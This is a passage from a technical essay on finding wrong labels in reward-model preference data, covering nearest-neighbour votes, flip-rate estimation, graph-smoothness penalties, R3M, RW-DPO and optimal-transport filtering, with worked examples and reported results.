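With two kinds of region, a rule that flags labels with four or fewer supporters would wrongly flag 644 correct labels per 10,000 pairs instead of 191, even though the average quality of the neighbours is the same. A team that has measured agreement by topic and density can reduce these false flags by using a separate match rate for each region.

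The last column is probably closer to open-ended preference data. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes matched only about 58 to 62% of held-out labels in HH-RLHF. A probe differs from a neighbour vote, but if each neighbour matches labels no more often than the probes did, all ten would have to contradict a label for the probability of an error to reach 0.94.

Errors can also depend on one another. If one rater misunderstood the task and labelled most of a neighbourhood, a wrong label there will match its neighbours, and the formula will give it a very low probability of error.

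### Choosing the number of neighbours

Using more neighbours averages out random errors, but each additional neighbour is farther away and less likely to share the pair's true answer. Zhu, Dong and Liu express this trade-off as a lower bound on the probability that a majority vote is correct:

(1 − δ_k) × P(most of k + 1 labels are correct)

The first factor comes from the relaxed clusterability condition and falls as k, the number of neighbours, grows. The second is calculated on the assumption that all the true answers match, and it rises with k. If 40% of labels are wrong, going from 5 neighbours to 20 multiplies the second factor by about 1.52. If all 5 neighbours share the pair's true answer 80% of the time, then using 20 gives a better bound only if all 20 share it at least 53% of the time. The researchers chose k = 10.

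The bound is pessimistic, because a vote needs only most neighbours to match. In one test on CIFAR-10, only about 36% of photographs had ten neighbours that were all in the right class, yet the detector still worked fairly well. A larger, less pure neighbourhood can do better than a small one. With a flip rate of 0.2, eleven independent votes from neighbours that share the answer 90% of the time produce the right majority about 96% of the time. Fifty-one votes from neighbours that share it only 75% of the time do so about 99% of the time. Both figures assume that the votes are independent, which is often untrue of distant neighbours because they come from the same wrong region.

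Bahri and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the vote disagrees with a label exactly when that label is not the most probable one at that point. Their result requires k to lie within a range:

- The minimum grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the probability of a label and one half. Halving Δ quadruples the number of neighbours needed, so near-ties require very large neighbourhoods.
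- The maximum is proportional to the size of the dataset, but shrinks when corrupted examples lie close together. In an embedding with many dimensions, it can shrink very quickly.

The theorem concerns the most probable label, so a considered minority preference counts as a label to flag.

Bahri and colleagues used 50 neighbours for small tables of measurements and 500 for images, and found that performance changed little over a wide range of k. They suggest that a fixed value such as 500 should work on large datasets. Using such a large fixed value is risky for preference data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, but a preference dataset may contain only 30 comparisons of, say, two explanations of the same tax rule. At least 471 of the 500 neighbours of any one of these would be comparisons about something else.

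A k of 10 to 20 neighbours is therefore a reasonable starting point for preference pairs. The team can compare a few values of k on the trusted pairs and check how many labels stay flagged as k changes. A label flagged at only one value of k is a weak candidate for corruption.

### Estimating the flip rate and setting the threshold

The posterior calculation needs a flip rate. A team with trusted labels for some pairs can estimate it by counting how often the original labels differ from the trusted ones. With 400 randomly chosen pairs and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is two percentage points. That may be precise enough for a single rate across the whole dataset, but 400 pairs are too few to estimate a separate rate for each of fifty topics.

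The neighbours offer another estimate, which requires no trusted labels. If a pair and its nearest neighbour always share a true answer, their labels agree with the same probability a as those of two raters who err independently at rate ε:

a = (1 − ε)² + ε², so ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

If neighbouring labels agree 68% of the time, the flip rate is 20%. This calculation doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

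Zhu, Song and Liu solve a more general problem in which the two directions of error have different rates. On preference data, this could happen if raters tend to choose whichever response appears first on the screen. Let e₁ be the chance of recording "second" when the first response is truly better, e₂ the chance of the opposite mistake, and p the share of pairs in which the first response is better. Three equations link these unknowns to frequencies that anyone can count:

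- P(a label says "first") = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₂
- P(a pair and its nearest neighbour both say "first") = p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₂²
- P(a pair and its two nearest neighbours all say "first") = p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₂³

Zhu, Song and Liu proved that patterns among three labels are enough to identify the error rates. A team measuring a position effect has to keep the order in which raters saw the responses, because randomising it would make the two error rates equal and hide the effect. The team also has to restrict the search to neighbours whose difference vectors point the same way, so that "first" means the same thing for all three labels.

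The method needs only two neighbours to share the pair's true answer, whereas a majority vote among ten needs most of them to. But it treats every mismatch between neighbours as a labelling error. If the nearest neighbour shares the true answer with probability q, the agreement rate satisfies

2a − 1 = (2q − 1)(1 − 2ε)²

With q = 0.9 and a true flip rate of 20%, agreement drops to 64.4% and the simple formula gives a flip rate of 23%. On clean labels with the same embedding, it gives 5%. A team that has measured q on trusted pairs can correct the overestimate by dividing 2a − 1 by 2q − 1 before taking the square root.

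This bias affects the threshold. Zhu, Dong and Liu offer two rules. The voting rule flags a label if most of its neighbours contradict it. The ranking rule takes the neighbour-based estimate of how many labels in each class are wrong and flags that many of the lowest-scoring labels in the class.

Their score is the cosine similarity between the vector of neighbour votes and the recorded label. With three or more classes, it can rank labels differently from a simple count of supporters. In one of their examples, one image's neighbours split 60%, 40% and 0% among three classes, and another's split 34%, 33% and 33%. If the first image's label is the 40% class and the second's is the 34% class, a simple count would treat the second label as more suspicious even though it won the vote, while cosine similarity would treat the first as more suspicious.

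A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the score is v / √(v² + (1 − v)²), where v is the share of neighbours that support the given label. This score always rises with v, so ranking pairs by it gives the same order as ranking them by neighbour agreement. The two rules therefore differ only in how many labels they flag.

On clean data, the ranking rule can flag far more correct labels than the voting rule. With ten independent neighbours that each share the true answer 90% of the time, the voting rule would flag about one correct label in 7,000, while the ranking rule with the uncorrected estimate would flag one in 19. The ranking rule is the better choice when a team trusts its flip rate and wants to use the whole distribution of scores, but it is a poor choice when the embedding is weak and the labels may be fairly clean.

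### What tests of the vote have found

Bahri and colleagues train a preliminary network and look for each example's neighbours in its logit layer, the final numbers the network uses to choose a class. They keep the examples whose labels agree with their neighbours' vote and train a new network on them. They tested this on six tabular and five image datasets, including CIFAR-10, with label errors they inserted themselves. When those errors were uniformly random, filtering followed by retraining was the best method in 27 of 33 comparisons that involved retraining.

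The nearest-neighbour method did worse on some image datasets when the inserted errors followed a fixed pattern, such as always relabelling one class as another specific class. Bahri and colleagues explain that a majority vote has more trouble removing such errors.

Their choice of layer does not transfer to reward models. An image classifier with ten classes has ten logits, but a reward model outputs only one number per response, so a comparison about a poem and one about a medical question could have the same difference in reward. A team would have to search for neighbours in an earlier layer, where memorised errors are still a risk.

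Zhu, Dong and Liu avoid this problem by taking their vectors from networks trained without the noisy labels. They measure success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors that are flagged). A detector that flags nothing gets 0, and the idealised ten-neighbour vote with a cut-off of four would get about 91%. Their most realistic tests used the mistakes of paid crowd workers, who mislabelled about 16% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

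| Detector | CIFAR-10, separate features | CIFAR-10, shared features | CIFAR-100, separate features | CIFAR-100, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour voting | 82.30% | 87.43% | 73.19% | 76.26% |
| Neighbour ranking | 83.28% | 87.45% | 74.67% | 79.21% |
| Deep k-NN | 56.21% | 82.98% | 57.40% | 72.33% |
| Confident learning | 55.85% | 69.76% | 64.58% | 67.64% |
| TracIn | 55.02% | 81.85% | 61.75% | 79.32% |

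Confident learning flags labels that a trained classifier gives a low probability, and TracIn flags examples that have an unusually large influence on their own predictions. In the "separate features" columns, the neighbour methods used a network trained on unlabelled images, while the others trained a network on the noisy labels. In the "shared features" columns, every method started from the same vectors, which came from CLIP, a network trained on images and text.

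When the methods used the same vectors, neighbour ranking's lead over deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 fell from 27 points to about 4, and TracIn matched neighbour ranking on CIFAR-100. So most of the original advantage came from better vectors. The deep k-NN figures come from the researchers' own reconstruction because its full implementation was not public.

Changing the embedding while keeping the detector fixed had a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, neighbour ranking reached 98% with features from a network trained on the correct labels, but only 60% with features learned from CIFAR-100. For a preference dataset, time spent improving the embedding is likely to help more than time spent refining the vote.

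*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) presents Relabeler, a tool tested on data that includes text and code. Relabeler adds a second check to the neighbour vote. It trains a classifier on a provisional clean set, made up of the labels that pass the vote. If the classifier agrees with a label that failed the vote, the tool moves that label into the clean set, and it repeats the process until no more labels move. This can recover correct labels near a boundary between classes, where neighbours are often misleading.

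For each remaining suspect, Relabeler chooses the label y with the largest value of

P(y | text) × P(recorded label | text, y)

The first factor comes from the clean classifier, and the second from a model of how errors arise, which Nguyen and colleagues train to imitate the labels in the suspicious set. If those labels are mostly correct but unusual, the error model will learn to reproduce correct labels instead of errors.

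The researchers inserted errors that depended on the content of each example, then compared Relabeler with the voting rule (Docta-V) and the ranking rule (Docta-R). On headlines labelled as clickbait or not, with 20% of the labels wrong, 96% of Relabeler's changes were correct and 1.7% of labels remained wrong. With the ranking rule, 85% of changes were correct and 3.7% of labels remained wrong.

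The results on source code were much worse. The ranking rule started with 20% wrong labels and finished with 39%. Only 24% of its changes were right, so it mostly turned correct labels into wrong ones. Relabeler finished with 19.85% wrong. Its reported precision was 33%, which with two possible labels means its changes must have added errors overall. This is consistent with the final 19.85% only if Relabeler changed very few labels and the share of labels corrupted at the start was slightly below 20%.

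Automatic correction can therefore do considerable damage if the embedding does not separate the answers. None of these tests used preference pairs. A version for preferences could run the second check with a linear reward on the difference vectors, but that reward would train only on labels that already matched their neighbours, so it could reproduce errors in the neighbours' labels.

### How many flags were right in real safety data

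Detectors are easy to score on errors that researchers inserted themselves, but real datasets come with no record of which labels are wrong. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) faced this problem when they used their voting and ranking rules to audit data for training harmless language models. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, they report finding and fixing label errors in an average of 6.16% of the data across 11 datasets. The share ranged from 2.22% for obscenity in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments, to 15.11% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. These are the shares the detector flagged, and the researchers note that human annotators had not fully verified them.

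The researchers verified one sample of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments from the toxicity labels in Civil Comments. In-house annotators judged the comments again and found 604 errors, 415 of them among the flagged comments. The researchers report this share, 68.71%, as the hit rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comments checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors according to in-house annotators | 415 | 189 |
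| Share wrong | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| Share of the full dataset | 4.82% | 95.18% |

The hit rate depends on the sample having equal numbers of flagged and unflagged comments. In the full dataset, unflagged comments are about twenty times as common as flagged ones. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives a recall of about 10% by the in-house standard.

Precision was also below one half, so changing all 1,000 flagged labels would have corrected 415 and spoiled 585. The annotators agreed with only 38% of the 903 proposed changes to "toxic", compared with 75% of the 97 proposed changes to "non-toxic".

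Some of these disagreements may reflect a different standard of toxicity. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of crowd raters found it toxic, so an in-house annotator who rejects that original label hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues also estimate that the detector saves about 90% of the human effort needed to find toxic comments labelled "non-toxic", assuming that such comments make up 3% of the data. Judging by the errors of both kinds in the sample, a reviewer would find a wrong label on 41.5% of flagged comments and 18.9% of unflagged ones, so reading flagged comments instead of unflagged ones would save a little over half of the effort.

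Even so, models trained on the changed labels did better. On the comments that people had checked, the F1 score rose from 47.33% to 53.89% for BERT and from 41.27% to 55.16% for GPT-2. This may be because about 86% of the original labels were "non-toxic" and most of the changes added toxic examples, which could help a model catch more toxic comments even if many of the changes were wrong. The higher scores therefore don't establish that the flags were accurate.

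We can learn little about preference labels from the result for Anthropic's data. The original labels record which of two conversations is less harmful, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues split every pair and labelled the preferred conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". If both conversations were harmful, one of them got a wrong label. They estimated error rates close to 50% in both directions, which means that these new labels carried almost no information about absolute harm.

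The split also put near-copies with opposite labels into the data, because most paired conversations differ only in the last response. Each conversation's nearest neighbour was probably the other conversation in its pair. Representing each pair as a single difference vector avoids the first problem, and excluding neighbours from the same conversation avoids the second.

The audit used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, which found the right answer in only 8.2% of Blair and colleagues' hard triplets. The difference between a request for harmful instructions and a refusal to give them may be the kind of distinction this encoder handles poorly.

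### Training on the vote instead of the label

A team could go further and replace every label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours. Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, give a theoretical argument for combining labels this way. Developers want a model that ranks responses correctly, but they train it by minimising a smoother quantity, such as the Bradley-Terry loss. Such a loss is consistent if minimising it with unlimited data also produces the best possible ranking.

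Cheng and Duchi show that this can fail when each training example contains a single label. In their setting, a model must rank three or more items by their normalised share of wins in pairwise comparisons. No convex loss on individual comparisons is consistent for this task across all patterns of preference. Squared error is consistent if the researcher first combines at least as many comparisons as there are items into win rates. The inconsistency result does not imply that the Bradley-Terry loss fails when the Bradley-Terry model is accurate.

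For classification, taking a majority vote over a growing number of labels provably makes a wide range of losses consistent, including some that are not consistent on raw labels. The basic version assumes several independent labels for the same input. A nearest-neighbour version combines an example's own label with those of its K neighbours. For preference data, the theory supports this version only to the extent that the embedding places examples with the same true answer near each other.

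Replacing labels with votes also discards information that a reward model needs. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time in one neighbourhood and 95% of the time in another. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the individual labels learns reward differences of about 0.4 and 2.9. After a majority vote, A wins every comparison in both neighbourhoods, so the loss keeps falling as either difference grows. Deleting every label that its neighbours contradict has the same effect, because it removes the labels from the 40% who preferred B.

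## Building smoothness into reward model training

A neighbour vote classifies each label once, before training. A team can instead build smoothness into training by adding a loss term that grows when similar comparisons receive different scores. Each comparison's score then falls between its own label and the labels of similar comparisons. If the score and the comparison's own label have opposite signs, that label is suspect.

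### The neighbour graph and its penalty

The method starts with a graph whose nodes are preference pairs, with edges joining each one to its nearest neighbours. The edge between pairs i and j has a weight W_ij, which is larger when the two comparisons are more similar. Each pair has a score s_i = r(x_i, A) − r(x_i, B), which is positive when the reward model favours the first response. The penalty adds up the weighted squared differences along the edges:

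penalty = Σ W_ij (s_i − s_j)², counting each edge once

This form is right when the difference vectors of the two pairs point in roughly the same direction. When they point in opposite directions, the term becomes W_ij (s_i + s_j)², so the order in which the responses are stored makes no difference, as in the neighbour vote.

In matrix form, the penalty is sᵀLs, where L = D − W is the graph Laplacian. W is the matrix of edge weights, and D is the diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of the edges at each node. (For two pairs that point in opposite directions, the entry in L is +W_ij instead of −W_ij.) With two nodes and one edge of weight 1, sᵀLs is s₁² − 2s₁s₂ + s₂², which is (s₁ − s₂)².

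Adding the penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss gives

total loss = Σ −log σ(y_i s_i) + λ sᵀLs

where y_i is +1 or −1 and λ is the penalty weight. After training, the detector flags pair i if y_i s_i is negative.

When a neural network computes the scores, it is trained on small batches, and each batch has to include some neighbouring pairs or the penalty will have no edges to act on. The edge weights should come from a fixed embedding. If they came from the network being trained, training could reduce the penalty by moving contradictory pairs apart instead of changing their scores.

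### Five comparisons and one odd label

The arithmetic is easiest with squared loss, which replaces the Bradley-Terry term with (s_i − y_i)². Setting the derivative to zero then gives a closed form:

(I + λL)s = y, so s = (I + λL)⁻¹y

Take five comparisons, each connected to the other four with weight 1, with labels +1, +1, +1, +1 and −1. The average label is 0.6, and the penalty shrinks each label's distance from that average:

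s_i = 0.6 + (y_i − 0.6) / (1 + 5λ)

| Penalty weight λ | Score of the four matching comparisons | Score of the odd one | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | −0.47 | No |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | Borderline |
| 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | Yes |
| Very large | 0.60 | +0.60 | Yes |

At λ = 0.1, the odd label contributes −0.73 to its own score and its neighbours contribute +0.27. At λ = 1, these contributions become −0.33 and +0.67, so the score changes from negative to positive.

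In a fully connected group with unit weights, the minority labels change sign when λ exceeds 1 divided by the majority's lead. A four-to-one split has a lead of three, so the threshold is 1/3. The threshold is 1 for a three-to-two split and 1/18 for a nineteen-to-one split. As λ grows, the result approaches a majority vote of the whole group.

A team can also calculate the score that a comparison would get without its own label. If h_i is the ith diagonal entry of (I + λL)⁻¹, this leave-one-out score is (s_i − h_i y_i) / (1 − h_i). For the odd comparison, it equals 1 at every positive λ because all its neighbours have the label +1. Leaving the label out is safer when λ is small, but it ignores the evidence from the label itself.

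The thresholds for squared loss don't carry over to the Bradley-Terry loss. With freely adjustable scores, the odd comparison changes sign at a λ of about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the value for squared loss. With a very large λ, all five scores approach log 4, or about 1.39, which corresponds to the first response winning 80% of the time. Unlike a majority vote, the smoothed score keeps the strength of the local preference.

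### How a large penalty erases a real boundary

Suppose raters compare a short answer with a long one on twelve questions. The short answer is better on eight everyday questions, and the long one is better on four medical questions because it includes necessary warnings. All twelve labels are correct, with +1 for the everyday questions and −1 for the medical ones. The embedding groups the questions by type, but a weak edge of weight 0.1 still connects each everyday question to each medical one.

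With squared loss and λ = 1, the everyday comparisons score 0.64 and the medical ones −0.27, so the detector flags nothing. At λ = 2.5, the medical scores reach zero. At λ = 5, they are +0.14, and the detector flags all four medical labels. As λ increases further, every score approaches the overall average of 0.33.

A smaller λ does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a rater had mistakenly reversed one of the four medical labels to +1, and unit weights connect the medical comparisons to each other. Any λ above 1/2 would flag the error if the medical group were isolated, but no λ flags it when weak edges connect the group to the everyday questions, because the eight everyday labels match the wrong label.

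Keeping only the strongest edges at each node helps because it can remove the weak links between groups. A team should then choose λ on trusted pairs, checking each topic separately, and see whether flags cluster. If the detector flags a whole connected group at once, the likely cause is a real boundary or a misunderstanding shared by several raters, rather than scattered slips.

### Manifold regularisation

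The penalty comes from work on learning with few labels. In *Manifold Regularization*, Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006) wanted to use unlabelled examples, which are usually much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. In one of their examples, there are two labelled points, one positive and one negative. A straight line between them seems the natural way to separate the classes until many unlabelled points show that the data has a circular structure.

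To use that structure, Belkin and colleagues assume that points close together along the shape the data forms have similar label probabilities. This suits preference data better than assuming that the labels themselves match, because two neighbouring near-ties can receive opposite labels even when the underlying probability is close to one half for both.

Their method minimises the sum of three parts:

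average loss on labelled examples + γ_A ‖f‖² + γ_I × (Laplacian penalty over all examples)

The middle part limits how complicated the function f can be anywhere in the space, and the last part limits how much it varies between neighbours. Belkin and colleagues keep both because a sample of points isn't enough to determine a function everywhere, and because the assumption about neighbours may be wrong. The trained function can also score new examples, whereas methods that work only on the graph cannot easily score a point outside it.

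For preferences, the unlabelled examples would be pairs of responses that nobody has judged. A developer can generate these cheaply and add them to the graph, where they may connect labelled comparisons that are otherwise far apart. But if the embedding separates the answers poorly, the unlabelled pairs could just as easily connect comparisons on opposite sides of a real boundary.

### Gaussian-process preference learning

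*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) achieves a similar kind of smoothness with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A kernel K(a, b) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together, so it can encode the initial assumption that similar responses have similar rewards. Chu and Ghahramani combined this distribution with a formula for the probability of each observed preference.

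If f is the list of rewards, the most probable rewards are those that minimise

Σ −log P(label | rewards) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f

The inverse kernel takes the place of the Laplacian here. The main difference is that the kernel compares single responses, while the graph above compares whole preference pairs. But a kernel on responses also determines how two comparisons are related. The covariance between the reward differences for A against B and for C against D is

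K(A, C) − K(A, D) − K(B, C) + K(B, D)

If the kernel is the inner product of two embeddings, the covariance between two comparisons equals d_i·d_j, the inner product of their difference vectors. This covariance is negative when the comparisons point in opposite directions, so the method needs no separate rule for orientation.

A Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. If a comparison has no close neighbours, the range of plausible reward differences is wide, so a team can decline to judge its label. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the framework to people who cannot tell two similar options apart and to choices that involve several conflicting goals. Both situations can lead to unexpected labels that are not errors.

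### Related work on rankings and choices

No published study appears to have used a Laplacian penalty over comparisons to find wrong human preference labels. The closest methods apply the penalty to something else.

To rank items that had no ratings, Agarwal (2008), in *Transductive Ranking on Graphs*, added a Laplacian penalty to a loss on pairs of items. The graph's nodes are the items, and the pairs come from numerical ratings, so a document rated 5 should rank above one rated 3. Pairs built this way cannot contradict each other the way raters' separate choices can.

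*How Many Pairwise Preferences Do We Need to Rank A Graph Consistently?* (2018) studies how few pairwise preferences are enough to recover the true ranking, assuming that items connected in a graph have similar positions in it. *Spectral Methods for Ranking with Scarce Data* (2020) also uses similarity between items to improve rankings when comparisons are few.

*Graph-Based Methods for Discrete Choice* (2022) treats people as nodes in a graph and uses a penalty that makes connected people's preferences more alike. In a simulation with 100 people and 20 items, one choice per person with the penalty gave a lower error than 1,000 choices per person without it. The researchers describe this as a best case because they generated the preferences from the same assumption that the penalty encodes. In a label audit, such a penalty can smooth away genuine disagreement between people.

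Some agent-training methods smooth rewards in other ways. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises different rewards for similar sequences of actions, but learns from demonstrations instead of preference labels. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) adds a smoothness term to a preference loss, but the term compares consecutive steps of a sequence, so the neighbours are close in time.

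### Smoothing rewards during reinforcement learning

*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) applies the closed form from the worked example after reward model training, smoothing the rewards that the model assigns while developers use it to train a language model. The paper builds on algorithms such as GRPO, in which the language model writes several responses to one prompt and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

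Li and colleagues connect eight responses to the same prompt in a graph, using the reward model's last hidden state as each response's embedding. The edge weight is exp(−distance² / 2b²), where b is the median distance in the group, so two responses at that distance have a weight of 0.61. They then replace the rewards r with (I + λL)⁻¹r, with λ = 1 for one language model and 0.5 for another.

Li and colleagues, like Belkin and colleagues, write the penalty both as a sum over all i and j and in matrix form. The sum counts every edge twice, while the matrix form counts it once, so code based on the sum needs half the λ to give the same penalty.

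On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the smoothed rewards raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 51.5% to 57.8% with GRPO. The gain was smaller when the edges were based on the language model's own hidden states, and edges based on the rewards alone made little difference. When Li and colleagues shuffled the embeddings so that the neighbours were wrong, the results were worse than with ordinary GRPO.

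Their other control is harder to interpret. It moves every reward the same fraction of the way towards the group average, and they report that strong smoothing of this kind makes the final model worse. But GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this smoothing almost exactly. According to their formula, the control should have matched ordinary GRPO, yet some AlpacaEval scores differed by about two points. Differences of that size may therefore be noise, though the largest gains from the graph are much larger.

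The method doesn't audit human labels. Across 120 groups, it reversed the order of about 6% of response pairs on average, but nobody checked whether people would agree with the new order. Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.87 between distance in the hidden space and difference in reward. Much of this correlation probably arises because the reward model computes the reward directly from the same hidden state. The correlation is evidence that the model's rewards are smooth in that space, but human preferences may not be.

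### Giving each label its own error term

A team can get some of the benefit of smoothing without a graph by limiting the reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, two comparisons with nearly identical difference vectors must get nearly identical scores. The reward function then can't fit a flipped label among correct ones, and the team can add a term for each pair to absorb the resulting error.

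Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, call their version of this R3M. They add an error term δ_i to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(recorded winner preferred) = σ(Δ_i + δ_i)

Here Δ_i is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. Training adds μ|δ_i| to the loss, where μ is a penalty weight between 0 and 1. This keeps most of the error terms at exactly zero. For a given reward model, the best value is

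δ_i = max(log(1/μ − 1) − Δ_i, 0)

Suppose the five comparisons from the worked example all share one reward difference. Without error terms, the best-fitting difference is 1.39, which gives the first response an 80% chance of winning. With μ = 0.3, the one label favoring the second response gets an error term of 3.36, and the shared difference rises to 2.51, or a 92.5% chance. This is an improvement if that label was a mistake, but it makes the model overconfident if raters really prefer the second response one time in five.

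With μ below 1/2, a label can get a positive error term even when the reward model agrees with it. At μ = 0.3, every label with Δ_i below 0.85 gets one. A team that uses R3M to find errors should therefore check that Δ_i is negative before flagging a label.

The choice of μ also affects how many labels receive an error term. Bukharin and colleagues report shares of 1.2% for Anthropic's dialogue data and 10.8% for OpenAI's summary data, but these are not estimates of the flip rate. Claude 3 agreed less often with labels that had positive error terms. This could be because the labels were wrong or because they were near-ties, which tend to have small reward differences.

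Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.88% to 64.13% on dialogue and from 57.71% to 62.13% on summaries. With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. In simulated robot tasks with inserted errors, R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings.

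The theory behind R3M is weaker evidence that it can identify errors. It assumes bounded rewards, a finite set of prompts and responses, and a number of corrupted labels that grows more slowly than the dataset. The main theorem also uses a penalty weight equivalent to μ = 1 in the formula above. At that value every error term is zero, so the version of the method it covers doesn't flag any labels as corrupted.

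Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that R3M can treat data as outliers in regions where the true reward changes abruptly. They regard this as useful because the model then fits the smooth regions better. For label auditing, however, this means R3M may mark correct labels as errors where preferences change quickly.

### How much one label can reveal

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) replaces the error term with a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the label, the model gives the recorded label a probability of wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). A weight of 1 keeps the label as recorded, 1/2 removes its influence, and 0 reverses it. The method, RW-DPO, starts with a model trained by ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and retraining the model. A label keeps its full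 weight unless the model's prediction contradicts it by more than a chosen cut-off.

They also prove a limit on what any detector can learn from one label per comparison. Suppose we know the true reward difference d exactly, and a label is equally likely to be reliable or reversed. Even the best possible test then makes a mistake with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is also the chance that a Bradley-Terry rater who makes no slip chooses the lower-reward response, which is 27% when the reward difference d is 1 and 12% when it is 2. No embedding can overcome this limit, because neighbours only help us estimate d, which the formula already assumes we know.

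Classifying every label correctly requires reward differences greater than roughly log n, where n is the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons, log n is about 9.2. At this difference, a careful rater would choose the lower-reward response about once in 10,000 times, so we would expect about one such choice in the dataset.

A more realistic flip rate makes flags on close comparisons even less reliable. If 20% of labels are flipped at random and a label contradicts a known reward difference d, the odds that it was flipped are 0.25 × e^|d|. The probability of a flip is therefore 40% for a difference of 1 and 83% for a difference of 3. Below a difference of 1.39, the label is more likely to be unflipped.

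Luo and colleagues also prove that their method can recover the clearer flips when a fixed share of labels is wrong, which R3M's theory doesn't allow. The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The reward difference is a linear function of a fixed number of features, and few comparisons lie near the boundary.
- Reward differences grow faster than log n as the dataset grows. Real raters don't become more decisive because a company collects more data.
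- Every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed, with no ties.
- The initial fit already points in nearly the right direction. Errors that depend on the content of the comparison can break this assumption, even if they affect only a minority of labels.

In a simulation that suits the method, the researchers flipped labels only on comparisons with true differences of at least 3.5, at rates of 5% and 10%.

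| Method | Flips flagged | Unflipped labels flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Error terms of the R3M type | 99% | 35% | 19% |

Trimmed logistic regression, which discards the labels that fit worst, flagged corrupted labels about as well as RW-DPO. R3M-type error terms produced many false flags, probably in part because they can be positive on close comparisons.

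Results were much weaker with a language model. The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. In 10,000 comparisons with a flip rate of 20%, that would be about 610 correct flags and 960 false ones. Some of the false flags may be original errors in UltraFeedback's machine-generated labels. The proofs also don't cover the experiment's settings.

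The trained models nevertheless performed well. Against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, RW-DPO won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons as the flip rate rose. PLC-DPO, which mixes each label with its reverse according to how strongly the model contradicts it, won 53.7%, 54.2% and 54.0%. Yet the labels that PLC-DPO corrected were no more likely to be flipped than labels picked at random. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped no labels, so a better final model is poor evidence that a method has found the incorrect labels.

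## Filtering labels by optimal transport

Neighbour votes and smoothness penalties compare each label with neighbours that the team chooses in advance. Optimal transport instead matches a whole batch of recorded labels to the reward model's predictions, using the matching with the smallest total mismatch. A variant called partial transport can leave some labels unmatched, which flags them as possibly corrupted.

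### Three loads of sand

Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Suppose three depots each hold one tonne of sand, three building sites each need one tonne, and the journeys cost the following amounts:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Depot B | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Depot C | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The cheapest plan sends A's sand to site 2, B's to site 1 and C's to site 3, for a total cost of 14. Any plan that includes the cheapest single journey, from A to site 1, costs at least 15. In general, if C_ij is the cost of moving one unit from depot i to site j and T_ij is the amount moved, optimal transport minimises Σ C_ij T_ij while emptying every depot and filling every site.

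Partial transport moves only a fraction κ of the material, and the optimization determines what stays behind. This fraction is called the mass quota. With κ = 2/3, the best plan sends A's sand to site 2 and B's to site 1, for a total of 4. Depot C keeps its sand and site 3 gets none.

### How SelectiveRM matches labels to predictions

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduced a method called SelectiveRM in May 2026. (The machine learning conference ICML lists the paper as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback*.) The recorded labels take the place of the depots, and the reward model's predictions take the place of the sites. The method works on single responses labelled 1 (good) or 0 (bad), rather than on preference pairs. Matching the label of response i to the prediction for response j costs

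C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, p_j)

Here z is a response's embedding, r_i is the recorded label, and p_j is the predicted probability that response j is good. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, which is −log p_j for a label of 1 and −log(1 − p_j) for a label of 0. A match has a low transport cost when the two responses are similar and the prediction fits the label.

Training repeats a short loop:

1. Embed every response once with a frozen pretrained network.
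2. Predict p for each response in a batch.
3. Calculate the cost of matching each label in the batch to each prediction.
4. Find the cheapest plan that matches a share κ of the labels.
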